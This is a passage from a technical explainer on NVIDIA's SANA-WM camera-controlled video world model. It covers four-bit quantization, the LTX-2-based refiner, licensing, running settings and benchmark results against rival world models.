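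SGLang's guide lists one sink frame and a history of two chunks as the defaults. A new chunk of three latent frames can therefore use 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 latent frames, or 8,800 tokens, instead of as many as 106,480 near the end of a one-minute video. The time per chunk stops growing, and the stored keys and values of the five softmax layers shrink from 4.8 GB to about 0.28 GB, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier memory estimates.

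The six latent frames of history cover only three seconds, so the model relies on the GDN state to retain anything older that isn't in the starting picture.

### Four bits per number

The last speed-up has the GPU store and multiply numbers in NVFP4, an NVIDIA format that uses four bits per number instead of the 16 SANA-WM normally uses during training. One bit holds the sign, two the exponent and one the fraction, according to *Serving sub-second Ideogram v4 without quality loss*, an engineering post by the AI hosting company fal. Apart from the sign, this leaves only eight possible values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

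To make such a coarse scale usable, NVFP4 gives each group of 16 numbers its own scale factor. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.12 and the factor is 0.02. Dividing the weights 0.12, 0.047 and −0.011 by the factor gives 6, 2.35 and −0.55. These round to 6, 2 and −0.5, which represent 0.12, 0.04 and −0.01. The first is exact, but the second is off by 15%.

Each weight takes about 4.5 bits, including the scale factors. If every weight used this format, the 2.6-billion-parameter generator would shrink from 5.2 GB at 16 bits to about 1.5 GB. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, which include the RTX 5090, can also multiply numbers directly in this format. Chen and colleagues found that NVFP4 cut the time SANA-Video takes to generate a five-second 720p clip on the RTX 5090 from 71 seconds to 29.

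If SANA-WM gained as much from NVFP4, its distilled model would take roughly 80 seconds to generate a one-minute clip without it. The four-bit format may therefore be what makes generation faster than playback. This estimate is rough because the two models use different VAEs and attention.

Rounding can visibly change a model's output. Engineers at fal found that a straightforward four-bit version of the image generator Ideogram v4 produced worse-looking images than the 16-bit original, and they had to train the model to tolerate the rounding. PyTorch's *Faster Diffusion on Blackwell* measured how much images from another generator, Flux.1-dev, differed from their 16-bit versions. The average difference on LPIPS, a perceptual measure where zero means identical, was 0.44 with four-bit NVFP4 and 0.11 with an eight-bit format.

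A large LPIPS difference doesn't necessarily mean a worse picture, because a small rounding error early in denoising can lead to a different but equally convincing image. For SANA-WM, a chair of another colour would usually be harmless, but a camera that turns too far would not be, and neither of these tests measures camera control.

### What the 34 seconds cover

Zhu and colleagues report how the causal model's speed changes as they add distillation, the attention sink and NVFP4. The table compares the starting and final versions of the causal model with the bidirectional model. The H100 times are calculated from throughput on eight GPUs, each generating its own clip.

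| Version | Hardware | Denoising steps | Time for a one-minute 720p clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional model | One H100 | 60 | 16 minutes |
| Full-step causal model | One H100 | 60 per chunk | 20 minutes |
| Full-step causal model with refiner | One H100 | 60 per chunk, plus refining | 22 minutes |
| Distilled streaming model with attention sink and NVFP4 | One RTX 5090 | 4 per chunk | 34 seconds, denoising only |

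The 34 seconds is the time to "denoise" the clip, according to the paper's abstract, although the introduction describes it as the time for "1-minute video generation". The efficiency figure also lists the VAE's time separately from the transformer's. Turning the latents into pixels therefore takes additional time, and so does the refiner. The released refiner wouldn't fit on an RTX 5090 all at once, because the card has 32 GB of memory and NVIDIA's documentation lists the refiner's weights at 38 GB.

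Denoising alone runs about 1.8 times as fast as playback. A minute of video has about 40 chunks, so each chunk contains 1.5 seconds of video and takes 0.85 seconds to denoise. For uninterrupted live video on one card, decoding and everything else would have to fit into the remaining 0.65 seconds, unless they can run during denoising.

The paper reports accuracy only for slower versions of the model. Its main comparison uses the "multi-step, undistilled" causal model, and the additional tests of the bidirectional model don't cover distillation either. Zhu and colleagues report no rotation error or picture-quality score for the distilled model, with or without four-bit arithmetic, so readers can't tell how well the video behind the 34-second figure follows the camera path.

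## Sharpening the video with a second model

SANA-WM's base generator determines the layout and movement of a video but leaves the picture soft, because the VAE discards fine detail and a small network with limited training can restore only some of it. The refiner, a much larger model, regenerates the detail. It adds a lot of noise to the latents of a generated clip, then removes the noise in three steps. The VAE then decodes the sharper result.

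NVIDIA had already tried adding a second model to SANA-Video in February 2026. NVIDIA's *Bet Small to Win Big* assigns "structure" to the small model and "texture" to the refiner. In its example of an astronaut hatching from an egg, the small model got the motion right but smoothed away the face inside the helmet and the grain of the shell. NVIDIA expected the time saved by a faster VAE to offset the extra step. Decoding an 81-frame clip took 0.9 seconds with LTX-2's VAE and 5.0 seconds with Wan's, which left time for a few refining steps.

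The refiner is an adapted version of LTX-2, the model that also supplied SANA-WM's VAE. Because both models use the same latents, the base generator's output can go straight into the refiner without being decoded into pixels first. This is another benefit of switching VAEs, besides the savings in memory and time. Hugging Face's documentation says that the second stage of LTX-2's own two-stage recipe also enlarges the output by a factor of two. SANA-WM's video stays at 720p, so its refiner only improves the detail.

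### Starting from mostly noise

Zhu and colleagues trained the refiner on pairs of latents. One of each pair, $x_l$, is rough and the other, $x_h$, is the high-quality target. Some pairs are synthetic. Others come from real videos that the team shrank and enlarged again, which blurs them. The training method is a variant of flow matching called truncated flow matching:

1. Mix the rough latent with random noise $\epsilon$ to get the starting point:

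$$x_1 = (1-\sigma_s)\,x_l + \sigma_s\,\epsilon, \qquad \sigma_s = 0.909375$$

2. Pick a random noise level $\sigma_t$ between 0 and $\sigma_s$, and find the matching point on the straight line between the clean target and the starting point:

$$x_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_h + \alpha\,x_1, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}$$

3. Train the network to predict the direction of that line from $x_t$:

$$v = \frac{x_1 - x_h}{\sigma_s}$$

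The method is "truncated" because the noise level never goes above 0.909, whereas ordinary flow matching goes up to 1.

For example, suppose one number in the latents should be 2, the base generator produced 1, and the noise is −1. The starting point is 0.091 × 1 + 0.909 × (−1) = −0.82. Halfway along the line, the value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.82) = 0.59. The target direction is (−0.82 − 2) / 0.909 = −3.10. Following it backwards from the starting point recovers the clean value, −0.82 + 0.909 × 3.10 = 2.

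Ordinary flow matching would give a direction of −1 − 2 = −3, which is almost the same. *Vorch-Director* (2026), which describes another system built on LTX-2, confirms that this ordinary direction is what LTX-2 learns to predict. Substituting the starting point into the formula for $v$ shows where the small difference comes from:

$$v = (\epsilon - x_h) + \frac{1-\sigma_s}{\sigma_s}\,(x_l - x_h)$$

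The first term is the ordinary target. The second is about a tenth of the base generator's error, or 0.1 × (1 − 2) = −0.1 in this example. Most of the refiner's task is therefore the denoising LTX-2 already does well, which helps explain why limited adaptation can be enough.

The rough video makes up 9% of the starting point by weight. If the latents vary about as much as the noise, the noise in any single number is ten times as strong as the signal. But the noise differs from number to number, so it tends to cancel out when the network combines many of them. Averaging 100 numbers that carry the same feature reduces the noise to about the strength of the signal, and averaging 10,000 leaves the signal ten times as strong as the noise. A latent frame contains about 113,000 numbers, so a wall that fills half the picture for several seconds can remain detectable after the mixing, while the scratches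 on its paint are lost and the refiner has to generate new ones.

Even this faint signal matters. When NVIDIA ran the earlier refiner from pure noise in four steps, the video's structure collapsed.

The refiner also receives the text, the camera path and a clean reference. During training, the reference is a noise-free slice of the target latents at the start of the sequence. Other tokens can attend to it, but it doesn't count towards the training error. There is no target when generating a new video, so the released code uses the first latent frame of the base generator's output instead. Like the attention sink in the streaming model, this frame helps preserve the look of the opening view, but it can't help with a room that the camera reaches later.

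### Training the slow model and using the fast one

LTX-2 comes in a slow version and a distilled version that needs few steps. Zhu and colleagues wanted the speed of the distilled version, but found that fine-tuning it directly was unstable. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that flow matching pulls the network back towards average predictions, which undoes part of the distillation.

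They instead trained the slow version and transferred what it had learned, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The refiner's LoRA has rank 384, so $B$ has 384 columns and $A$ has 384 rows. LTX-2's video layers are 4,096 numbers wide. A square matrix of that width has 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together have 3.1 million, or 19% as many.

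This makes training lighter, but the added weights are small only compared with LTX-2. Lightricks' file list for *LTX-2.3*, a later and larger version, includes another LoRA of the same rank that takes up 7.61 GB. At two bytes per number, that is 3.8 billion numbers, more than SANA-WM's whole base generator has.

After training the LoRA on the slow model, the team added $BA$ to the distilled model's weights without further training. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the slow model and 0.56 in the distilled one, and LoRA training on the slow model raises it by 0.03. The merged weight is 0.56 + 0.03 = 0.59. This works if the change that makes the model fast and the change that adapts it to long videos don't interfere much. Lightricks' file above contains the first of these changes, the distillation of LTX-2.3, as a LoRA.

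The merged refiner takes three steps, which start at noise levels of 0.909, 0.725 and 0.422. In the example above, a perfect network would move the value from −0.82 to −0.25, then to 0.69 and then to 2. A copy of the LTX-2 code uploaded by salmankhanpm shows that these three steps are the last of eight in a schedule for generating video from scratch. SANA-WM's base generator in effect replaces the first five, which settle the overall layout and lower the noise level only from 1 to 0.909.

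### A whole minute or three latent frames at a time

The refiner can process the whole clip at once or work through it in blocks of three latent frames. *Add SANA-WM camera-controlled image-to-video pipeline* (lawrence-cj, 2026), a proposed addition to the diffusers software library that includes code by Haoyi Zhu, describes the second method. Each block can draw on the reference frame and up to ten latent frames (about five seconds of video) that the refiner has already finished. This limit keeps the work per block constant, as the streaming model's attention window does.

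Sources differ on whether the refiner works better on blocks or on a whole clip. According to lawrence-cj, the refiner was trained on blocks, and a whole clip is "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike its training data. SGLang's guide pairs the whole-clip refiner with the bidirectional model and says this combination gives the highest quality for a single clip. For the streaming model, the guide uses blocks by default.

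Because the refiner works in blocks with a five-second history, it may draw details differently when the camera returns to an earlier place. Suppose it draws a poster in second 5 and again in second 50. By then the first version has left the history, and the only guide is the base generator's rough picture under heavy noise, so the lettering could easily come out differently.

The benchmark results on such returns are mixed. Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of frames from nearly the same viewpoint in videos from the full-step causal model. With the refiner, PSNR rose from 14.16 to 14.46 decibels on the Simple camera paths and from 14.10 to 14.80 on the Hard ones. But SSIM, which is higher when frames are more structurally similar, fell from 0.333 to 0.292 on the Simple paths and from 0.327 to 0.312 on the Hard ones. The refiner's added sharpness may itself lower SSIM, because mismatched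 textures look more alike when they are blurred.

### What happens without the adaptation

Zhu and colleagues ran the same one-minute latents through the original LTX-2.3 refiner to test whether the extra training was necessary. The table also includes the unrefined output. All figures are for the full-step causal model, and higher is better for every metric except rotation error.

| Measure | Camera paths | No refiner | Original LTX-2.3 refiner | SANA-WM's refiner |
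|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging quality | Simple | 69.69 | 38.16 | 72.12 |
| | Hard | 69.12 | 37.17 | 71.38 |
| Dynamic degree | Simple | 72.50 | 0.00 | 61.25 |
| | Hard | 92.50 | 0.00 | 91.25 |
| Subject consistency | Simple | 87.46 | 94.25 | 88.62 |
| | Hard | 85.93 | 93.15 | 87.26 |
| VBench overall | Simple | 79.29 | 71.37 | 80.62 |
| | Hard | 79.60 | 71.16 | 81.89 |
| Rotation error (degrees) | Simple | 7.59 | 8.65 | 4.50 |
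| | Hard | 10.02 | 27.38 | 8.34 |

The video was much worse with the original refiner than with none. Imaging quality, which reflects flaws such as blur and noise, fell by almost half. Dynamic degree, the percentage of videos with substantial movement, fell to zero in both sets of 80 videos.

Yet subject consistency rose to its highest value in the table. VBench calculates it by comparing frames, so videos that hardly change score well. The overall score includes several measures of this kind and gives dynamic degree only half weight. As a result, the blurry, nearly frozen videos still scored 71.37 on the Simple paths, ahead of the rival model HY-WorldPlay at 68.82.

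The rotation error suggests that "frozen" may be slightly too strong. On the Simple paths, the error was only about one degree higher with the original refiner than with no refiner. Either the view still turned but was too blurred for the motion test to detect, or the Simple paths turn so little that a nearly still camera scores well. On the Hard paths, which include larger and faster turns, the error almost tripled.

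This test shows that an off-the-shelf refiner can't simply process a full minute of SANA-WM's output, but the added weights may not alone explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues gave the original refiner the whole minute at once, though it was made for much shorter clips, and did not try it on short blocks. They also say their own refiner started from LTX-2, not LTX-2.3, so the two refiners may differ in more than the adaptation.

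Part of the adapted refiner's rise in consistency on the Simple paths may come from calmer video, since the number of videos with substantial movement fell from 58 to 49. Calmer video can't explain much of the similar rise on the Hard paths, where the number fell only from 74 to 73.

The drop in rotation error from 7.59 to 4.50 degrees is more surprising, because the refiner is supposed to handle texture. It receives the camera path, so it may correct the viewpoint. Sharper frames may also make it easier for Pi3X to recover the camera's direction, in which case part of the gain would come from easier measurement. Zhu and colleagues don't separate these two effects.

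### How many parameters the full system has

The refined results come from a 2.6-billion-parameter generator and a 17-billion-parameter refiner, for a total of 19.6 billion. The paper's main results table lists both sizes, but its table on repeat visits and picture quality over time lists the refined system as "2.6B". Someone who reads only that table could credit the generator with improvements that depend on the refiner. The refined system is more than twice the size of HY-WorldPlay (8 billion) and almost four times the size of Matrix-Game 3.0 (5 billion). LingBot-World, at 28 billion, is the only larger system in the comparison.

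The figure of 17 billion is hard to trace. HaCohen and colleagues report that LTX-2 has 14 billion parameters for video and 5 billion for sound, or 19 billion in total. The released refiner's 38 GB of weights would also come to 19 billion parameters at two bytes each. SANA-WM makes no sound, so the lower figure may leave out some of the audio parameters, but Zhu and colleagues don't say.

The base generator's size is easier to confirm. Its file is 10 GB, which at four bytes per parameter is about 2.5 billion parameters, close to the paper's figure, although the file name and lawrence-cj's description both give 1.6 billion.

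These totals exclude the language models that turn the prompt into numbers. The base generator uses a version of Gemma 2 with about 2 billion parameters, and LTX-2 uses Gemma 3 with 12 billion. Adding both brings the system to roughly 34 billion parameters. Leaving them out is common practice, and HaCohen and colleagues do so for LTX-2.

Parameter counts exaggerate the refiner's share of the computing because the refiner takes so few steps. They are more useful for estimating memory use and the cost of building such a system. The training budget that Zhu and colleagues report excludes the data and computing that Lightricks used for LTX-2, but the 4.5-degree rotation error also depends on them.

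## Getting the model and running it

NVIDIA released SANA-WM in stages. The paper and the first weights came out in May 2026, according to Xie and colleagues' release notes. Those weights were only for the bidirectional model, and NVIDIA's documentation for that release promised more versions later. For a short time the weights were available without a working script. In *I Can`t find inference_sana_wm.py*, Lovru asked where the file was, and another user replied with a link to the script for SANA-Video, a different model.

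The other versions came out later, and Efficient Large Model, the NVIDIA and MIT team that hosts the weights, now lists three sets, labelled bidirectional, streaming and chunk-causal. The chunk-causal set is presumably the full-step causal model, the version with the 4.5-degree rotation error and the 36-fold throughput. None of the sets is labelled as four-bit, so RTX 5090 owners may have to convert the streaming model themselves to approach the 34-second denoising time. SANA-Streaming, a similarly named release from June, edits existing videos and is not a version of SANA-WM.

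People can run the weights with NVIDIA's own code, which came first, or with SGLang, whose guide covers the bidirectional and streaming models but not the chunk-causal one. In June, lawrence-cj proposed adding the bidirectional model to the diffusers library, using a converted copy of the weights. Hugging Face's model page shows an automatically generated diffusers example, but it is a poor place to start because it loads the unconverted weights and has no camera path.

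It is less clear how much of the training code is public. Xie and colleagues describe their repository as containing complete training and inference pipelines for the SANA family, but the documentation for SANA-WM's first release explains only how to generate video. Anyone planning to fine-tune the model should check for a working training script before renting GPUs.

### Which licences apply

NVIDIA released SANA-WM's code and the generator's weights under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. Some reports give the wrong licence for the model. Clauday's *NVIDIA Open-Sources SANA-WM, a Minute of 720p Video on One GPU*, for example, lists CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, which forbids commercial use. That licence covers the text and figures of Zhu and colleagues' paper.

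But GitCode's *SANA-WM (Bidirectional)*, a copy of NVIDIA's model card, says that the refiner and the VAE keep the licence of LTX-2, the Lightricks model they come from. Running without the refiner doesn't avoid this licence, because every version of SANA-WM needs the VAE to turn latents into pixels.

| Component | Licence | When a user needs it |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's code | Apache 2.0 | To run or adapt NVIDIA's scripts |
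| Base generator | Apache 2.0 | Always |
| VAE | LTX-2 Community License | Always |
| Refiner | LTX-2 Community License | For refined video |
| Gemma 2 text encoder | Google's Gemma licence | Always |
| Gemma 3 text encoder | Google's Gemma licence | For refined video |
| Pi3X weights | CC BY-NC 4.0 | When NVIDIA's code has to estimate the intrinsics |

The last row applies when a user leaves out the camera's focal lengths. NVIDIA's code then estimates them by running Pi3X on the starting picture, and the public weights of Pi3X are for non-commercial use. A company can avoid using Pi3X by supplying the focal lengths itself.

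The licence for the Gemma 2 text encoder is also easy to overlook. Hugging Face's *SANA-WM_bidirectional Overlay* tells users to accept it before downloading the model from Google. NVIDIA's code instead downloads the team's own public copy, which skips the acceptance page but presumably doesn't change the terms.

The training data is the least settled part of the licensing. SpatialVID-HQ and OmniWorld, which supplied three-quarters of the clips, both have non-commercial licences. DL3DV has its own terms, Zhu and colleagues found no clear standard licence for Sekai, and MiraData's videos may still be subject to the terms of the sites that hosted them. The Apache licence covers what NVIDIA allows users to do with its weights, but not whether the owners of the training videos have a claim against someone who sells a product built on the weights. Before using SANA-WM commercially, a company should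 read the LTX-2 and Gemma terms and get legal advice on the training data.

### Choosing a mode

SGLang offers three modes. One uses the bidirectional weights, and the other two use the streaming weights.

| Mode | Weights | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional | Bidirectional | Best quality for a single clip | The user must choose the length and the whole path in advance, and generation is slow |
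| Batch streaming | Streaming | Returns a long clip quickly as one file | Each chunk can't use information from later ones |
| Live | Streaming | The user can steer while watching | Lower default resolution, and the server must keep the session in memory |

The bidirectional mode suits a planned shot, such as a slow move through a building for a film. Batch streaming suits someone who wants to try many camera paths quickly and keep a few. But independent tests found that the streaming model follows the camera path much less accurately, so a path that works well in one mode may not work as well in the other.

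In live mode, the user's program opens a connection and sends the starting picture and the prompt. The server returns frames in batches, and the program can send new key presses at any time. If the program doesn't set a number of frames, the server keeps generating until the user disconnects or the session reaches an optional limit on chunks. SGLang keeps the model's stored history for the whole session, whereas batch streaming releases it after each request. The two streaming modes don't produce identical video, even with the same path.

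Live mode generates 832-by-480 video by default because smaller frames take less time. Each latent frame has 390 tokens (26 by 15) at that size, compared with 880 at 1280 by 704. The user can request the larger size, but at 16 frames a second its uncompressed frames take about 43 megabytes per second, so JPEG and WebP are better choices over an ordinary internet connection.

People who only want to try the model can use a demo in their browser. Xie and colleagues link to one hosted by Reactor. Another, on Hugging Face, runs the bidirectional model without the refiner, so its picture is softer than the full system's.

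### Disk space and memory

The full bidirectional download is about 96 GB, and most of it is for the refiner.

| File | Size |
|---|---|
| Base generator | 10 GB |
| VAE | 2 GB |
| Refiner | 38 GB |
| Gemma 3 text encoder for the refiner | 46 GB |
| **Total** | **96 GB** |

GitCode's copy of the model card lists the refiner at 41 GB instead of 38, which would bring the total to 99 GB. The smaller Gemma 2 text encoder downloads separately and adds a few more gigabytes. Without the refiner and its text encoder, the generator and VAE take up 12 GB.

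The generator's file name contains "1600m", although the model has 2.6 billion parameters. The label probably comes from the original SANA image generator, whose 1.6-billion-parameter version Xie and colleagues named "Sana_1600M". SANA-WM descends from that family, and the label seems to have stayed as the network grew. The label has caused some confusion, since Chen and colleagues call SANA-WM a 1.6-billion-parameter model in the HLA-WM paper.

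Generating video takes far more memory than the generator's 10 GB file size. Zhu and colleagues measured a peak of 49.2 GB on an H100 for a one-minute clip from the bidirectional model without the refiner. The full-step causal model with the refiner peaked at 74.7 GB, which barely fits on an 80 GB card.

NVIDIA's code has two options for cards with less memory. `--offload_vae` moves the VAE to system RAM when it isn't encoding or decoding, and `--offload_refiner` loads the refiner only after the generator has finished. SGLang can also move the generator and the text encoder out of GPU memory, and does so more aggressively on cards with less than 30 GB.

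Offloading can be slow because it moves weights back and forth. lawrence-cj tested the proposed diffusers code on one H100 with offloading on. For a 50-second clip, the generator took five and a half minutes at 30 steps, and the refiner took almost 31 minutes. In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, refining a full minute of video added about two minutes. Offloading may explain much of the gap, but the two tests also used different code. lawrence-cj's timings were erratic, and refining a 10-second clip took 29 minutes, nearly as long as refining the 50-second one.

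A refining job that runs for half an hour or more can easily be interrupted on a shared cluster, so lawrence-cj added an option to save the refiner's progress after every block and resume from there.

### Turning keys into a path

NVIDIA's example path, `w-80,jw-40,w-40,lw-60,w-100`, uses three of the eight available keys. The keys `w`, `a`, `s` and `d` move the camera forward, left, back and right. The keys `i` and `k` tilt it up and down, and `j` and `l` turn it left and right. `none-40` holds the camera still for 40 frames.

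The example sets the speed to 0.055 units per frame and the turning rate to 1.2 degrees per frame. The table gives the camera's positions from its starting point onward, calculated on the assumption that the camera always moves in the direction it faces.

| Segment | Seconds | Turn | Distance (units) | Units ahead of start | Units left of start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `w-80` | 5 | None | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |
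| `jw-40` | 2.5 | 48° left | 2.2 | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| `w-40` | 2.5 | None | 2.2 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| `lw-60` | 3.75 | 72° right | 3.3 | 10.8 | 3.1 |
| `w-100` | 6.25 | None | 5.5 | 15.9 | 0.9 |

The camera travels 17.6 units in 20 seconds, swinging out to the left and coming most of the way back. The units should be roughly metres, because the model trained on metric paths. A path this long suits a street or a large hall, but in a small room it would run through a wall.

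NVIDIA's example moves and turns the camera faster than anything in the paper's benchmark. At 16 frames a second, its turning rate of 1.2 degrees per frame is 19.2 degrees a second, above the benchmark's limit of 12. The camera moves at 0.88 units a second, compared with a limit of 0.4 metres. The published accuracy figures therefore don't cover turns as fast as those in the example. To stay within both limits, a user can set the turning rate to 0.75 degrees per frame and the speed to 0.025 units per frame.

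The same string can also produce different paths in different software. The default speed is 0.05 units per frame in NVIDIA's code and 0.04 in SGLang, so the example would cover 16 units in NVIDIA's code and 12.8 in SGLang. SGLang also turns the camera slightly whenever it moves sideways, with a coefficient of 0.4. If this means 0.4 times the normal turning rate, a 30-frame step to the right turns the camera about 14 degrees to the right. Supplying the camera poses directly is a safer way to get a pure sidestep or the same path in both programs.

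### Settings for a full minute

A full minute needs 961 frames, but NVIDIA's code generates 161 by default, or 10 seconds. SGLang's default is 49 frames, or three seconds. The frames in the action string should add up to 960, because the starting picture is the remaining frame. This command stays within the benchmark's speed limits:

```
python inference_video_scripts/inference_sana_wm.py \
  --image street.png \
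  --prompt street.txt \
  --action "w-240,j-240,w-240,j-240" \
  --translation_speed 0.025 \
  --rotation_speed_deg 0.75 \
  --num_frames 961 \
  --no_action_overlay \
  --output_dir results/street
```

The camera moves forward six metres, turns around over 15 seconds, returns to its starting point and turns around again. It ends in the same pose where it began, so the last frame should match the starting picture, which makes the path a quick test of the model's memory. The test is easier for the streaming model than it looks, because its softmax layers always keep the first latent frame. Comparing views from the middle of the outward and return trips would need a different path, such as one with an extra full turn at the halfway point, because the camera faces the opposite way on the return.

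The distance the camera travels should suit the scene. Zhu and colleagues limit travel in their benchmark to 60% of the scene's median depth. If half of a picture lies within five metres of the camera, the limit would be three metres. By the same rule, the command above would need a scene with a median depth of at least 10 metres.

NVIDIA's code crops and resizes the starting picture to 1280 by 704 pixels, which cuts off the top and bottom of a typical photograph. It also draws the pressed keys on the finished video unless the user adds `--no_action_overlay`, as in this command.

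### Common mistakes

Most of these mistakes still produce a video, so users may blame the model for a wrong setting.

| Mistake | What the user sees | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving SGLang's video requests at 24 frames a second | A one-minute clip lasts 40 seconds, and everything moves 1.5 times too fast | Request 16 |
| Using a picture whose estimated field of view falls outside 25 to 120 degrees | NVIDIA's code stops with an error | Supply the intrinsics |
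| Measuring the focal lengths on a resized picture | Objects shift by the wrong amount when the camera turns | Measure in pixels of the original picture |
| Choosing a frame count that isn't a multiple of eight plus one | lawrence-cj's code changes the length of the clip; SGLang does not accept the count as valid | Use 161, 321 or 961 |
| Running SGLang without the refiner's files, or with the setting that skips it | The picture is soft and the job finishes early | Check the files and the setting |
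| Running the bidirectional model with SGLang's default settings | The result differs from NVIDIA's, because SGLang uses 20 steps and guidance of 4.5 | Set 60 steps and guidance of 5 |

The VAE handles the frames after the starting picture in groups of eight, so the requested frame count must be a multiple of eight, plus one. For example, 961 frames are the starting picture and 120 full groups. SGLang's whole-clip refiner drops the first frame from the finished file, so a request for 321 frames correctly returns 320.

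A wrong frame rate is the easiest mistake to fix. The frames are the same at either rate, so the user can save them again at 16 frames a second without regenerating them.

Wrong focal lengths are harder to notice. Suppose a photograph is 4,032 pixels wide and has a focal length of 2,900 pixels, which gives a horizontal field of view of about 70 degrees. Scaling the photograph to a width of 1,280 pixels reduces the focal length to 921. If the user enters 921 for the original photograph, the software calculates a field of view of 131 degrees. NVIDIA documents its 25-to-120-degree check only for values that the code estimates itself, so the check may not catch this error. In live mode, SGLang doesn't use Pi3X. If the user leaves out the intrinsics, SGLang makes a simple guess based on the picture's size.

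The prompt can also conflict with the camera path. SGLang's guide pairs the prompt "a camera moving forward and turning left" with a path that turns right for 160 frames before it turns left. A prompt that describes only the street, the weather and the light avoids this problem.

### Whether it runs in real time

On one data-centre GPU, the streaming model can generate video faster than it plays back, but only without the refiner. Chen and colleagues measured its speed for the HLA-WM paper on an NVIDIA H200, using four denoising steps and 1280 × 704 frames. The full-minute times are calculated from their rates.

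| Streaming model | Frames per second | Time for 961 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Without refiner | 22.4 | 43 seconds |
| With block-by-block refiner | 8.3 | 116 seconds |
| With whole-clip refiner | 7.7 | 125 seconds |

Playback needs 16 frames a second. Without a refiner, the model generates frames at 1.4 times that rate, which leaves some time for sending the video to the user. With either refiner, it runs at about half the necessary speed, so a live viewer would spend about half the time waiting. The whole-clip refiner also delays live video because it can't start until the generator has finished the clip.

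The model can generate video fast enough for live playback and still respond slowly to controls. A 24-frame chunk plays for 1.5 seconds and takes about 1.1 seconds to generate at the unrefined rate. The model needs the camera path for a chunk before it starts generating, so a key press just before that point affects the picture about 1.1 seconds later. A key press just after it has to wait for the next chunk, which raises the delay to about 2.6 seconds. These estimates assume that the server starts each chunk as late as it can, and they leave out network delays. Delays of this length are acceptable for exploring a landscape but much too long for an action game.

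Lowering the resolution would raise the speed. If speed rose in proportion to the drop in tokens, the block-by-block refiner would reach about 19 frames a second on an H200 at the default live size of 832 by 480, just above playback speed. The actual gain is probably smaller, because some of the computation doesn't shrink with resolution. For live use on several GPUs, SGLang recommends splitting one session across eight, but this gives up the single-GPU operation that makes SANA-WM attractive.

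## How the authors tested it and what the numbers show

Existing benchmarks did not cover minute-long world models, so Zhu and colleagues built their own, SANA-WM-Bench. It has 80 starting pictures, 20 each of game-style, indoor, city and natural scenes. Each picture comes with two one-minute camera paths, one Simple and one Hard. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro made the pictures, and Qwen3.5, a vision-language model, wrote prompts describing each scene without mentioning camera movement. Efficient-Large-Model has published the pictures, prompts and paths for anyone to download as *SANA-WM-Bench*, under a licence that allows commercial use.

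The 80 test pictures were newly generated, so they are unlikely to match anything in a model's training videos, which makes the test fairer. But none of them is a photograph, so the results may not carry over exactly to a user's own photos.

The Simple paths come from 10 templates, including arcs, S-curves, figure-eights and routes that double back. The 10 Hard templates add larger turns, steep tilts, vertical movement and double loops. Each template has 11 to 15 waypoints, which software joins into a smooth curve followed at a roughly constant speed. Each set uses its 10 templates about eight times each to cover 80 scenes, so the paths vary less than the scenes.

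The software fits a camera path to a picture by using Pi3X to estimate the lens and the distances in the scene. The path may cover at most 60% of the scene's median depth. If it would bring the camera within 30 centimetres of a surface that Pi3X detects, the software lowers the maximum speed by 30% and tries again, up to three times. This check covers only surfaces visible in the starting picture, so a path can still run through a wall that the model generates later.

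The camera turns slowly even on the Hard paths, which include what the paper calls "whip-pan events". The benchmark limits rotation to 12 degrees a second, so a quarter turn takes at least 7.5 seconds.

### Measuring whether the camera followed the path

As in the five-second tests of the camera branches, Pi3X recovers the camera's path from each generated video, and the software aligns it with the requested one. It then calculates the remaining angle between the two camera directions in each frame:

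$$\theta_t = \arccos\frac{\operatorname{tr}(R_t^\top \tilde R_t) - 1}{2}$$

Here $R_t$ is the requested rotation and $\tilde R_t$ the recovered one. Their product is the rotation that separates them, and its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) gives the angle. If the requested path turns 48 degrees left and the camera turns 43, the trace is 1 + 2 cos 5° = 2.992, and the formula returns 5 degrees. The rotation error is the average of this angle over all frames and videos.

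At a focal length of 640 pixels, an error of 4.5 degrees shifts an object that belongs in the middle of the picture by about 50 pixels. Zhu and colleagues report only averages, so 4.5 degrees could mean that every video is off by that much, or that 76 videos are off by 2 degrees and four by 52. The error grows over the minute. For the EchoWM paper, Zhang and colleagues later measured 0.49 degrees over the first 15 seconds of the Simple paths, though they don't specify which version of SANA-WM they used.

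NVIDIA's *SANA-WM 80-Scene Benchmark*, the guide to running the test, labels the translation errors as relative, so they are useful for ranking models but not for predicting how many metres off a camera will be. The paper's combined camera error adds little to the translation error because it consists mostly of it. For the refined full-step causal model on the Simple paths, rotation contributes about 0.11 and translation 1.39.

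The benchmark does not test SANA-WM's metric accuracy, because the alignment also rescales the path. If the requested path is six metres long and the camera travels only three metres along a route of exactly the right shape, the software doubles the recovered path and finds no error.

Position errors can also add to the rotation error, because alignment rotates the whole path to fit one set of camera positions to another. If a model turns correctly but follows the wrong route, the best fit may tilt the path and make its turns look wrong.

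### The rivals and the main results

Zhu and colleagues compared SANA-WM with four open models:

- Infinite-World, the smallest, condenses earlier frames into a layered memory that doesn't need camera poses.
- LingBot-World, the largest, accepts a continuous camera path.
- HY-WorldPlay aims to keep a scene's geometry consistent during long interactive sessions.
- Matrix-Game 3.0 has a long-term memory and is the only rival that the team ran at 720p.

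Every model generated one video per scene and path, chunk by chunk, in its slower, undistilled mode. Lower is better for the two camera errors, and higher for VBench.

| System | Resolution | Rotation error, Simple / Hard (degrees) | Translation error, Simple / Hard | VBench Overall, Simple / Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-World | 480p | 16.55 / 41.31 | 1.98 / 2.49 | 79.18 / 79.51 |
| LingBot-World | 480p | 10.47 / 18.99 | 2.01 / 1.65 | **81.82** / **81.89** |
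| HY-WorldPlay | 480p | 17.89 / 35.46 | 2.36 / 2.34 | 68.82 / 70.46 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 720p | 12.96 / 18.79 | 1.83 / 1.67 | 78.53 / 78.79 |
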